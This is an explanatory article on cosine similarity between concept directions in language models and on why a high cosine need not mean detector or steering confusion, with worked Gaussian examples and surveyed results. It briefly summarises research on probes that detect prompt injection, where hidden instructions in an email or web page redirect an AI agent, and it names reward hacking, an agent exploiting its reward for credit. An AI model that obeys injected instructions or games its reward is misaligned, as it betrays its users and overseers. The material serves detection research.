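# Cosine similarity between concept directions, and why high overlap need not mean confusion

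## What the cosine measures and what counts as confusion

A concept direction is a vector inside a neural network that researchers take to represent one human concept, such as honesty or anger. Researchers often compare two concepts by computing the cosine similarity of their directions, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the directions point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. Cosine similarity is separate from confusion, which occurs when a detector for one concept reacts to the other, or when a push towards one concept brings out the other. Researchers measure the two in different ways, though many people take a high cosine similarity as a sign of confusion.

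### Activations and concept directions

Most large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token position has a list of d numbers, called its activation. Each layer reads this list and adds its output back to it, and the running list is called the residual stream. The model's choice of next token depends on the residual stream, so editing the stream changes what the model writes. *VIAS* (2026) uses this to steer a model towards several values at once.

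An activation is a point in a space of d dimensions, where d is typically a few thousand. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, by Park, Choe and Veitch, defines the linear representation hypothesis as the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in such a space. If the hypothesis holds, a researcher can measure a concept by checking how far an activation extends along its direction, and can intervene by adding that direction to the activation.

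*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because finding a linear direction for one concept in one model is little evidence about other concepts or models. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only when it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the evaluation dataset. The same conditions apply to a cosine between two concept directions.

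### Three ways to get a direction

The simplest recipe is the difference in means. The researcher collects texts that express the concept and texts that express its opposite, averages the activations of each group, and subtracts:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 1,036 concepts, using 1,000 synthetic stories for each concept and 1,000 for an antagonist. It treats the pair as the unit because a concept's name does not determine a direction by itself. Honesty minus deception, for example, gives a different vector from honesty minus tact. *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses no opposite, and defines the concept vector as the activation on a prompt about the concept minus the mean activation for 152 neutral words.

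Another way to get a direction is to train a linear probe, a classifier (usually logistic regression) that multiplies each activation by a vector of weights w and adds up the result to get a score. Training adjusts w until the scores separate the two groups as well as possible, and the trained w is the direction. The difference in means depends only on the centres of the two groups, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, while the probe depends on all the training activations. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes how the two directions can differ as a result. If an unrelated feature has a direction that is not quite perpendicular to the truth direction, variation in that feature changes the truth score, and logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to reduce this effect.

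The size of the gap depends on the data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the mean cosine between probe weights and the difference in means for compassion was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in the Llama model and 0.80 in the Qwen model, where the honest and dishonest activations overlapped more.

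The third object, a steering vector, is a direction put to use. While the model generates text, the researcher replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h + αv

where α sets the strength. Often v is just the difference in means. It can also come from direct optimisation: Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, adjusted v by gradient descent until the steered model gave high probability to chosen completions. In all three of their models the optimised vectors were almost perpendicular to the difference-in-means vectors for the same behaviour, with cosines no larger than 0.04 in size, although the two types had comparable effects. So even "the" direction of a single concept depends on the recipe, and a cosine between two concepts means little unless the same recipe produced both.

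### The cosine and its chance level

For two vectors u and v the cosine is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The vectors u = (3, 4, 0) and v = (3, 0, 4) have inner product 3×3 + 4×0 + 0×4 = 9, and each has length 5, so their cosine is 9/25 = 0.36, an angle of about 69 degrees. Making v ten times longer doesn't change the cosine, because the length cancels. The overlap comes entirely from the first coordinate, the only one that is nonzero in both vectors. If that coordinate were 6 instead of 3 in both, the cosine would rise to 36/52, or about 0.69, even though the difference between the vectors would stay the same.

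In high dimensions, two directions picked at random are nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that one lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other, a vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) use this as their baseline in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. At d = 4,096 the standard deviation is 0.016, and they count a cosine as above chance when it exceeds two standard deviations, about 0.03. Nguyen and colleagues use a threshold of 0.05, which they describe as more than three standard deviations. That is correct at d = 4,096, but 0.05 falls slightly short for their smallest model, where d = 2,560 and three standard deviations are 0.059.

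A cosine of 0.3 at d = 4,096 is therefore about 19 standard deviations from chance, but the angle between the vectors is still about 73 degrees. Squaring the cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, here 9 percent, and the remaining 91 percent is perpendicular. Two vectors can easily have a cosine far above chance without pointing in nearly the same direction. Zeng and colleagues found a cosine of 0.47 between a happy–sad vector from text and one from images in UniAR, a model that generates both. That cosine is 30 standard deviations above chance, yet the vectors are 62 degrees apart, even though they nominally represent the same concept.

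The random baseline is probably too strict for real concept vectors, because activations do not use all their dimensions equally. The cosine between two random vectors in a 100-dimensional subspace has a standard deviation of 0.1, whatever the value of d. A cosine near 0 is also weak evidence. Lee and colleagues note that reports of perpendicular directions for separable concepts became less convincing once others observed that even random concepts are almost perpendicular in high dimensions.

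Negative cosines need the same careful interpretation. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), the cosine between the "true" and "false" directions, averaged over 16 models, was less negative than −1, the value one might expect. The probe that generalised better gave the less negative cosine.

Sampling noise also lowers cosines. Researchers check for it with split-half agreement, the cosine between two estimates of the same direction made from separate halves of the data. When Scherbakov and colleagues used only eight stories per pole, two independent estimates of the same concept had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, compared with 0.994 or better for halves of the full set. If the noise in two concept vectors is independent, their measured cosine is roughly the true cosine multiplied by the square root of the product of their agreements. In the eight-story data, two concepts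 with a true cosine of 0.8 would then have a measured cosine of 0.31 to 0.38.

Probe weights tend to be noisier than differences in means. In one comparison on English text, *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) found a split-half agreement of 0.858 for differences in means and 0.516 for probe weights. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five probes for one behaviour and takes a cosine well below 1 to mean "genuinely different directions". Noise complicates that interpretation, because fitting the same type of probe to different halves of one dataset can also give a cosine well below 1.

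### Common offsets and centring

In many models, all activations share a large offset from zero, a property known as anisotropy. This offset raises the cosine between any two of them. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or 0.98, although their second coordinates, the only ones that vary, have opposite signs. Centring subtracts the common average, here (10, 0), which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1.

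In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) treat an activation as the sum of a concept part, an offset that every activation shares, and noise. Averaging over many texts removes the noise but not the offset. They averaged GPT-2 XL's activations separately for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then looked up the tokens each average pointed to most strongly. All three averages had the same top five tokens, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted the mean activation on general training text, the fantasy vector pointed to "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports vector to "victorious" and "triumph".

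Zeng and colleagues found that two random text activations in the middle layers of UniAR had a mean cosine of 0.75. Rescaling the activations to unit length and centring them reduced it to 0.17. Their steering vectors did not change, because subtracting one mean from another cancels the shared offset. The warning about offsets therefore applies to cosines between raw activations or raw class averages, and a high cosine between two difference-in-means vectors needs another explanation.

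High overlap between concept directions often comes from a component that the concepts really do share. Anger and fear vectors measured against neutral words both include whatever marks a text as emotional. Subtracting the average over a set of concepts can remove this component. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) subtracts the mean of the class means from every activation. But the cosines then depend on which concepts are in the set. With only two classes, the centred class means are exact opposites, so their cosine is −1 whatever the concepts are. With ten centred means of equal length, the average cosine between pairs must be −1/9. Comparing cosines across studies therefore requires knowing what each study subtracted.

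Centring also leaves the spread of the data unchanged, so a few dimensions with very large variance can still dominate the cosine. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders. Where variance was well spread, the best alternative beat the cosine by a negligible 0.001 in rank correlation with the reference labels. On the nine encoders whose variance was concentrated in a few directions, the margin was 0.055, and it nearly vanished after Parupudi projected those directions out. The study tested sentence embeddings, not concept directions. For embeddings, one remedy is to weight the inner product by the inverse of the data's covariance, which scales down the high-variance dimensions. For two concept directions, computing the cosine with the covariance itself as the weight gives the correlation between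 the scores they produce on the data.

### Three kinds of confusion

Cross-classification occurs when a classifier has to assign each text to one of several concepts and picks the wrong one. The usual record is a confusion matrix, with a row for the true concept and a column for the assigned one. With invented figures for 100 texts per concept:

| True concept | Assigned honesty | Assigned humility | Assigned loyalty |
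|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Humility | 20 | 77 | 3 |
| Loyalty | 1 | 4 | 95 |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal of the confusion matrix. The classifier labels 20 humility texts as honesty, but only 8 honesty texts as humility. The cosine between the two concept directions is the same in either order, so no formula that uses only the cosine could give both numbers.

A cross-concept false alarm depends on whether one detector's score passes its own threshold, not on how that score compares with other concepts' scores. Suppose a humility text scores 3 on a humility detector and 2 on an honesty detector, on a common scale, and both thresholds are 1.5. A classifier that picks the higher score labels the text correctly, but the honesty detector still fires. If the scores were 1.0 for humility and 1.2 for honesty, the classifier would be wrong and neither detector would fire.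 The false alarm rate and the classifier's error rate can therefore move independently. Measuring either one requires clean labels, because a frank admission of a mistake is both humble and honest, and an honesty detector that fires on it is correct.

Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to summarise a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

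A probe's score has to come from texts outside its training set. Nguyen and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would mention a hint in its reasoning. Every probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on its own training data, because the activations had more dimensions than there were examples. On new questions from GPQA, a set of hard science problems, the probes for single types of hint scored 0.61 to 0.70.

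The choice of negative examples matters just as much. An AUROC of 0.99 for honesty against deception doesn't show whether the direction separates honesty from humility. An inaccurate direction can also have a good AUROC. Scherbakov and colleagues' eight-story vectors were unstable, yet they separated concept from antagonist in unseen stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93.

To test for off-target steering, a researcher adds the honesty vector while the model writes and checks whether the text becomes more humble. Zeng and colleagues test for the intended concept by showing a second language model the steered and unsteered outputs in random order and asking which shows more of a named quality. Asking about a different quality would make this an off-target test. The test needs the unsteered output as a baseline because a reply may be humble without steering. It also needs a moderate steering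 strength, α, because in their text experiments fluency collapsed once α passed the level at which the intended concept peaked.

Cross-classification and cross-concept false alarms are faults of a detector built on top of the model, and they can occur even when the model handles both concepts well. Off-target steering shows how the model behaves after an intervention. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives a reason to treat detection and intervention separately. A general truth direction may suffice for monitoring, but steering with it made the models slightly less truthful, while steering with most domain-specific directions made them more truthful.

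### From high cosine to confusion

Some exact arithmetic supports inferring confusion from a high cosine. Adding a vector of length α along one direction raises the reading along another by α times their cosine. At a cosine of 0.8, a push of 5 towards honesty raises the humility reading by 4, so it is natural to expect false alarms when detecting humility and humble prose when steering towards honesty. Cosines are also easy to compute. A computer can calculate them for all 536,130 pairs in a set of 1,036 concepts from the vectors alone, whereas testing for confusion requires labelled texts or steered outputs for each pair. And engineers working on search and retrieval already treat nearby vectors as similar in meaning.

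*VIAS*, a recent paper on steering, starts from the observation that different values can produce similar steering vectors, and warns that reweighting vectors on the same axis cannot create a new direction. This is true when the vectors lie on exactly one axis. At a cosine of 0.9, though, each vector still has a part perpendicular to the other that is 44 percent as long as the vector itself, and that part may be enough to tell the concepts apart. Whether it is enough depends on factors the cosine doesn't measure. For a detector, these are how widely the activations scatter around their class means and where the threshold sits. For steering, it depends on what the later layers do with the added vector.

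## A constructed example with two concepts at cosine 0.8

A model with only two dimensions is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose its activations on neutral text scatter around (0, 0), those on text with concept A around (3, 1), and those on text with concept B around (3, −1). The scatter is Gaussian (bell-shaped), with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. Neutral text sits at the origin, so the difference-in-means directions against neutral are simply a = (3, 1) and b = (3, −1), and

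cos(a, b) = (9 − 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8

The first coordinate is the shared component, like the emotional tone common to anger and fear, and only the second coordinate separates A from B. A cosine of 0.8 is realistic for related concepts. In the language model Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues measured cosines of 0.850 between warmth and care and 0.943 between warmth and empathy.

The cosine does not depend on the noise level σ, so it stays at 0.8 whether the clouds of activations are tight and well separated or wide and overlapping.

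### Choosing between A and B

A simple classifier scores each text on both directions and picks the higher score. For an activation (x, y) the A score is 3x + y and the B score is 3x − y. The difference is 2y, so the shared coordinate cancels and the classifier only checks whether y is positive. On A texts, y has mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The classifier is wrong when noise pulls y below 0, which happens with probability

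error = Φ(−1/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. By symmetry the error on B texts is the same. At σ = 0.25 it is Φ(−4), about 0.003 percent, or three texts in 100,000. At σ = 1 it is Φ(−1), about 16 percent.

The general form takes two more lines. Let both means lie at distance r from neutral, with cosine c between them. The squared distance between the means is r² + r² − 2r²c, or 2r²(1 − c). The best boundary runs halfway between them, so an activation has to stray half that distance, r√((1 − c)/2), to land on the wrong side. Dividing by σ gives

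error = Φ(−(r/σ) × √((1 − c)/2))

With r = √10 and c = 0.8, this is Φ(−1/σ) again. The formula holds in any number of dimensions because only noise along the line joining the two means can move an activation across the boundary. It is a special case of a standard statistical result, which *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) gives as Φ(−Δ/2), where Δ is the distance between the two means in units of noise. No classifier has a lower error for equally common Gaussian classes with the same noise.

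The cosine fixes one factor in the formula. The other, r/σ, is the strength of the concept's signal relative to the noise, and it matters just as much:

| Cosine | Error at r/σ = 2 | Error at r/σ = 5 | Error at r/σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 0.02% | below 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 0.6% | below 0.0001% |
| 0.8 | 26.4% | 5.7% | 0.08% |
| 0.95 | 37.6% | 21.5% | 5.7% |
| 0.99 | 44.4% | 36.2% | 24.0% |

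Two perpendicular concepts with a weak signal (r/σ = 2) get mixed up more often than two concepts at cosine 0.95 with a strong one (r/σ = 10). At a fixed signal strength, a higher cosine always means more errors, so the cosine is informative when comparing pairs with similar signal strength. Raising the cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces accuracy as much as halving the signal, which is why 5.7 percent appears twice in the table. To keep the error at 1 percent, r/σ has to be 3.3 for a perpendicular pair, 8.5 at the warmth–care cosine of 0.850, and 13.8 at the warmth–empathy cosine of 0.943.

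It is hard to say which column real models belong in. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) estimated the distance between the two classes for tasks such as telling true statements from false ones, and found it was more than 20 noise units in every dataset. For the largest model, however, the samples had fewer texts than the model's 8,192 dimensions, and estimates from such small samples tend to be too high.

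### A separate detector for A

Suppose an engineer wants only an alarm for A. The engineer collects A texts and neutral texts, takes the direction a, and puts the threshold halfway between the two groups' mean scores. This midpoint is a common choice; *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for example, uses it. On the score 3x + y, neutral text averages 0 and A text averages 10, so the threshold is 5.

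B texts average 3×3 − 1 = 8 on the same score. The score's standard deviation is σ√10, or 0.79 at σ = 0.25, so the average B text is 3.8 standard deviations above the threshold of 5, and 99.99 percent of B texts set off the A detector. With the same activations, directions, noise level and cosine of 0.8, the classifier that chooses between A and B mislabels three texts in 100,000.

| σ | Classifier picks the wrong concept | B text sets off the A detector | Neutral text sets off the A detector |
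|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 99.99% | below 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 97.1% | 0.08% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 82.9% | 5.7% |

Reducing the noise makes the classifier more accurate but increases the false alarms on B. The average B text falls on the wrong side of this threshold, so only noise can put a B text on the correct side. An engineer who tested the detector only on A texts and neutral texts would see almost no errors at σ = 0.25 and would miss the problem.

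For means of equal length r, the A detector gives A texts an average score of r², so the threshold is r²/2, and B texts average cr². The average B text therefore crosses the threshold whenever the cosine exceeds 0.5, and the share of B texts that set off the detector is

false alarm rate = Φ((r/σ) × (c − 1/2))

A stronger signal lowers the false alarm rate when the cosine is below 0.5 and pushes it towards 100 percent when the cosine is above 0.5. So a high cosine is a warning for this kind of detector, provided that its threshold is at the midpoint and its training data did not include B.

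Researchers who study human perception distinguish the same two tasks. In a discrimination task, an observer judges whether a briefly shown shape was a square or a diamond, and in a detection task, whether there was a shape at all. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* notes that where observers set their threshold matters more in detection, and that they may detect a stimulus using cues other than the feature the experimenter has in mind. The A detector relies on such a cue, since most of its score comes from the first coordinate, which A and B share.

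Some of the errors come from the threshold, and an AUROC can show how much it matters. Ying and colleagues give the AUROC for Gaussian scores as Φ(SNR/√2), where SNR (the signal-to-noise ratio) is the gap between the two classes' mean scores divided by the standard deviation of the score. For A against B along direction a, the gap is 10 − 8 = 2, the SNR at σ = 0.25 is 2.5, and the AUROC is 0.96. The A detector therefore ranks most A texts above most B texts, even though nearly all of both exceed the threshold of 5. Raising the threshold to 9 would cut the false alarms on B from 99.99 to 10 percent, but the detector would also miss 10 percent of A texts. Lowering both error rates further would require a different direction.

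### Retraining with B among the negatives

The direction a is wrong for this job because the training data contrasted A texts only with neutral ones. Suppose the engineer replaces half the neutral texts with B texts. The negatives now average (1.5, −0.5), and the difference in means becomes (1.5, 1.5), which is 27 degrees away from a. On the score x + y, A texts average 4, B texts 2 and neutral texts 0. The midpoint between the A average and the average of all negatives is 2.5, so the B average is now below it. At σ = 0.25, the false alarm rate on B falls to 7.9 percent.

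A linear probe can turn further, because its training penalises mistakes on individual texts. When noise is low, the best linear boundary leaves the widest gap between A's centre and the centres of both kinds of negatives. Its direction is (1, 3), which is at 53 degrees to a and perpendicular to b. A texts average 6 on the score x + 3y, while B and neutral texts average 0. With the threshold at 3, the false alarm rate on B is 0.007 percent. Changing the detector does not change the overlap between the concepts, since A texts and B texts still differ from neutral text along a and b, at a cosine of 0.8.

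The same direction comes out if the engineer skips the retraining and removes from a the part that lies along b:

(3, 1) − 0.8 × (3, −1) = (0.6, 1.8)

*Probing the Probes* (2025) tried a correction of this kind on image models. It collected images that wrongly set off a concept detector and found that they contained things that often appear with the concept, such as sky with buildings and roads with cars. It then computed a direction for these false positives and removed it from the concept vector. For most concepts, images generated to activate the corrected vector tended to show the intended concept more clearly.

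Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, measured the effect of this retraining in practice. They trained probes on six open models to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. The rival concept was harmless text formatted like an attack. With the usual training data, the median probe flagged 96 percent of these look-alikes. After they added other look-alikes to the negative examples and changed nothing else, it flagged 12 percent.

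Retraining mostly reduced false alarms on the kind of example added to the negatives. Kale and Vishwanath also had clean copies of each attacked conversation, identical up to the same point but without the injection. Adding only those copies to the negatives cut false alarms on clean copies from 57 to 22 percent but left false alarms on look-alikes at 89 percent. Training on look-alikes also halved false alarms on harmless instructions to human readers, from 85 to 42 percent, although no probe was trained on such instructions. An engineer who retrains a detector against B can't assume that it will ignore a third concept C.

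Retraining also makes the detector worse at separating A from neutral text, because the new direction puts much less weight on the first coordinate, where the two differ most. The effect is negligible at σ = 0.25. At σ = 1, the original detector misses 5.7 percent of A texts and the detector along (1, 3) misses 17 percent. False alarms on neutral text rise by the same amount, but false alarms on B fall from 83 to 17 percent.

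Kale and Vishwanath also found that, in applications the probes had not seen in training, the probe trained with the full set of added data flagged only 58 percent of attacks written as plain text, while the standard probe flagged 95 percent. Much of that drop seems to come from the threshold, because the retrained probe ranked these attacks above clean conversations more reliably (an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78). Its scores were lower in the new applications, so fewer of them passed a fixed cut-off.

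### Steering along A

If readings are measured along vectors of length 1, steering by 1 towards A raises the A reading by 1 and also raises the B reading, the off-target one, by 0.8. These increases are exact at the layer where the researcher adds the vector, but the effect on the model's output depends on how later layers use the two readings.

Suppose first that they compare the readings. From a neutral start, a push of length α leaves A ahead by 0.2α, so A wins at every strength and a harder push makes the win clearer. Many parts of a network compare scores through a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. If the options are A, B and neutral, and each begins with a score of 0, each has a probability of one third:

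| Push towards A | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 46% | 37% | 17% |
| 5 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | below 0.1% |

Weak steering makes B slightly more likely, mostly by taking probability from neutral. Strong steering makes B less likely than it was without steering, even though B's score rises by 8. A researcher studying a network like this would report spillover if they tested only weak steering, but none if they tested only strong steering.

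The outcome differs if a later layer responds to each reading alone. Suppose one unit switches on when the A reading passes 1.58, half of A's natural level, and another does the same for B. Starting from neutral, a push towards A switches on the A unit at 1.58 and the B unit at 1.98, so steering activates A alone only in the narrow range between them. The result also depends on the starting point. If a text already leans towards B, with a B reading of 1 and an A reading of 0.8, a push of 0.75 towards A raises the B reading to 1.6 and the A reading to 1.55, which switches on the B unit but not the A unit.

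However, a model built this way would have trouble even without steering. The B unit is on at A's centre, where ordinary A texts lie, and a push of 3.16 from neutral lands on that same point. If a model handles ordinary A texts without drifting into B, its later layers must either compare the A and B readings or read B along some direction other than b. Off-target output in such a model would have to come from pushes beyond the natural range or from texts that were not neutral to begin with.

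The overlap can be removed from the steering vector, as it can from a detector. A push along (1, 3) leaves the B reading unchanged and raises the A reading by 0.6 per unit of length, so it must be 1.7 times as long as a push along A itself to have the same effect on A. At a cosine of 0.95, it would have to be 3.2 times as long. Longer pushes are riskier, since Zeng and colleagues found that fluency collapsed at high steering strengths.

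There is some evidence that overlap affects what real models do when several concepts are active together. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) used SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates short commands into sequences of actions, and ranked the commands by the cosines between the concepts in each. The ranking predicted accuracy in many settings, whether it used the largest, average or smallest cosine in the command. These concepts arrive together in the input, whereas in steering a researcher adds a vector. The algebra allows both outcomes for steering, and only tests on steered output, like those on emotional speech, can show which one a given model produces.

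### Where the assumptions matter

In the example, A and B are equally far from neutral. If B's centre is instead at (6, −2), twice as far out in the same direction, the cosine is still 0.8, but the two centres are 4.2 apart rather than 2. At σ = 1, the error of the best linear boundary between A and B drops from 16 to 1.7 percent. The classifier that picks the higher raw score now gets the average A text wrong, because that text scores 10 on A's direction and 16 on B's. It needs unit-length directions or an offset for each score.

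The A detector now gives far more false alarms than the B detector. The average text for each concept scores 16 on the other concept's detector, but A's threshold is 5 and B's midpoint threshold is 20. At σ = 0.25, only 0.6 percent of A texts set off the B detector. In general, the average B text crosses A's threshold when the cosine exceeds half the ratio of A's length to B's. If B is twice as long as A, any cosine above 0.25 is enough. If B is less than half as long as A, the average B text stays below A's threshold whatever the cosine. Texts can be classified accurately even at a cosine of 1 if the lengths differ, as they might for annoyance and rage. For example, centres at (3, 1) and (6, 2) point the same way, but at σ = 0.25 a cut-off between them would almost never put a text on the wrong side.

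The least realistic assumption is that noise is equal in every direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that the variance in one large model was concentrated in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. When noise is uneven, the error depends on how much of it lies along the line between the two means. Gaussian noise is a better approximation. Ying and colleagues checked their probes' scores within each class and found that 73 percent of the skewness values (a measure of lopsidedness) were within 0.5 of zero, and 79 percent of the kurtosis values (a measure of tail weight) were within 1. Small departures from a Gaussian still matter far from the mean, so a predicted error of 16 percent is more trustworthy than one of 0.003 percent.

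The calculations also assume that A and B are equally common. When one is rarer, the best boundary moves towards it by an amount that depends on the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the formula. Suppose B texts are 99 times as common as A texts. At σ = 0.25, the boundary shifts from y = 0 to y = 0.14, and the classifier still catches 99.97 percent of A texts. At σ = 1, it shifts to y = 2.3, beyond A's own centre, and the classifier labels 90 percent of A texts as B. This boundary minimises the total number of mistakes, but it makes the classifier nearly useless for detecting A.

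Every detector here is linear. A detector that instead fired on activations within a distance of 1 from A's centre would, at σ = 0.25, catch 99.97 percent of A texts and almost never fire on B, without any B texts in its training data. This works in two dimensions, but with the same noise in 4,096 dimensions, a typical A text would lie about 16 units from A's centre, and random variation in that distance would mostly hide the gap of 2 between A and B. A linear detector avoids this problem because it ignores noise in every direction except its own, but that direction must separate A from whatever other texts the detector is run on.

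## Near neighbours among 1,036 concept vectors, and a similarity measure that counts confusions

Scherbakov and colleagues computed 1,036 concept vectors, and many pairs of them have a cosine of at least 0.8, the value in the constructed example. They used the same method and the same kind of text for every vector, so the cosines are comparable, and the set is a natural place to look for confusion between neighbouring concepts.

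### Matched stories

For each concept, Scherbakov and colleagues wrote a sentence or two contrasting it with a named antagonist. The guidance for "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking", for example, describes one agent that works towards the intended objective and another that exploits the reward system for credit. A language model then invented a premise and characters and used them to write two stories, one for each pole. Two generator models did this for ten premises in each combination of ten genres and five languages, giving 1,000 stories per pole (2 × 10 × 10 × 5). All of the stories, about 2.07 million, cost roughly $500 to generate.

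They ran the stories through Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. For each story, they averaged the activations over all tokens after the first 50. The concept vector is the mean of these averages for stories at one pole minus the mean for stories at the other. Both stories in a pair have the same premise, characters, genre and language, so the subtraction cancels most of what these shared features contribute to the activations.

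The vectors need fewer stories to classify well than to settle on a stable direction. With 128 stories per pole, the median AUROC on unseen stories was 0.985 to 0.997, but two independent vectors for the same concept had a cosine of only 0.91 to 0.93. Vectors from two halves of the full set had a cosine of 0.994 or better. The larger sample explains only part of that increase, since going from 128 to 500 stories per pole should raise the cosine to only about 0.98. The rest probably comes from the matching, because the halves kept each story with its partner while the smaller samples drew the two poles separately.

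Concept vectors need more stories to converge when the two poles use similar words. Truthfulness versus lying and loyalty versus betrayal are among the slowest 5 percent to converge in all three model families.

### Families and close neighbours

To find groups of similar concepts, Scherbakov and colleagues linked each Qwen3-8B vector to its nearest neighbours by cosine and ran a community-detection algorithm on the resulting network. They named 15 of the 25 groups it found. The average cosine between members varies a good deal from one family to another:

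| Family | Members | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | gemma-2-9b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and compromise | 29 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Honesty and owning up | 42 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Warmth and care | 67 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Hiding and deflecting | 45 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Creativity and imagination | 63 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Random sets of the same sizes have an average cosine of about 0.07. The high figures for Qwen3-8B are partly circular, because the algorithm grouped the vectors by their cosines in that model. The network also contained the negative of every vector, so a contrast could join a family with whichever sign fitted. The members of each family have nearly the same average cosines in the other two models, which is better evidence because the families came from Qwen3-8B.

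An average cosine of 0.76 among 29 vectors means that they mostly share one direction. Their average cosine with the family's mean direction is √((1 + 28 × 0.76)/29), or 0.88. The part of each vector perpendicular to that mean distinguishes agreeableness, mediation, bargaining and diplomacy from one another, and it is typically about half as long as the vector itself.

The paper details the neighbours of one vector, warmth versus coldness in Qwen3-8B. Besides the cosines of 0.943 with empathy and 0.850 with care, this vector has a cosine of 0.887 with emotional availability versus withdrawal. Its median cosine with the other 1,035 concepts is 0.163. The cosines decline gradually, with no gap separating near-duplicates from concepts that are merely related.

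Families of emotion vectors have similarly soft boundaries. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) also used synthetic stories to compute vectors for 171 emotions in Gemma 2 27B, following a method Sofroniew and colleagues had applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The vectors formed intuitive families, but about a third of the family assignments changed when Hollowell repeated the clustering from a different random start.

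### Positive and negative tone

Much of the overlap comes from a few components that many concepts share. Scherbakov and colleagues scaled all the vectors to length 1 and applied a singular value decomposition, which finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of their total squared length, then the next largest, and so on. The first direction accounts for 23.8 percent of the total in Qwen3-8B, 24.6 percent in gemma and 22.8 percent in Llama. Qwen3-8B's share implies that a typical concept vector in that model has a cosine of about 0.49 or −0.49 with the first direction.

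They interpret this direction as valence (positive versus negative tone). In Llama, earning trust versus breaking trust has a cosine of 0.90 with it, collaboration versus sabotage 0.87, and exploitation versus mutual respect −0.80. The shared direction alone guarantees a cosine of at least 0.57 between the first two, whatever else the model represents about trust and collaboration. It contributes 0.90 × 0.87 = 0.78, and the remaining parts of the two vectors are too short to change the total by more than 0.21 either way.

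Using named antagonists doesn't remove this component. Scherbakov and colleagues chose them partly to avoid a problem with emotion vectors like Hollowell's, which are computed by subtracting the mean over all the emotions in the set. Most emotions in such a set are negative, so a vector for calm mainly points from negative to positive. But contrasts like honesty versus deception and compassion versus cruelty also run between good and bad, and tone is still the largest thing they have in common. The first principal component of Hollowell's set accounts for a similar share of the variance, 26.7 percent, although the calculation differs because principal component analysis first subtracts the mean vector.

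Scherbakov and colleagues checked the interpretation against outside data, Amazon product reviews. They took 100 reviews for each combination of ten product categories and four star ratings (one, two, four and five), and computed a sentiment direction as the mean activation on five-star reviews minus the mean on one-star reviews. The four rating groups lined up in order along this direction at every layer, and it separated one-star from five-star reviews with an AUROC of 0.978.

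The AUROC that Scherbakov and colleagues report is for a direction they computed from the reviews, although they conclude that a direction found from the concept stories also separates reviews by sentiment. The evidence linking the review direction to the stories is its cosine of about 0.3, in the middle layers, with the mean of all the concept vectors, which closely follows the leading direction. That is far above chance, but the two directions still differ widely. The review check therefore supports a connection with sentiment, but also suggests that the shared component includes much else, perhaps moral approval, which matters little in a product review.

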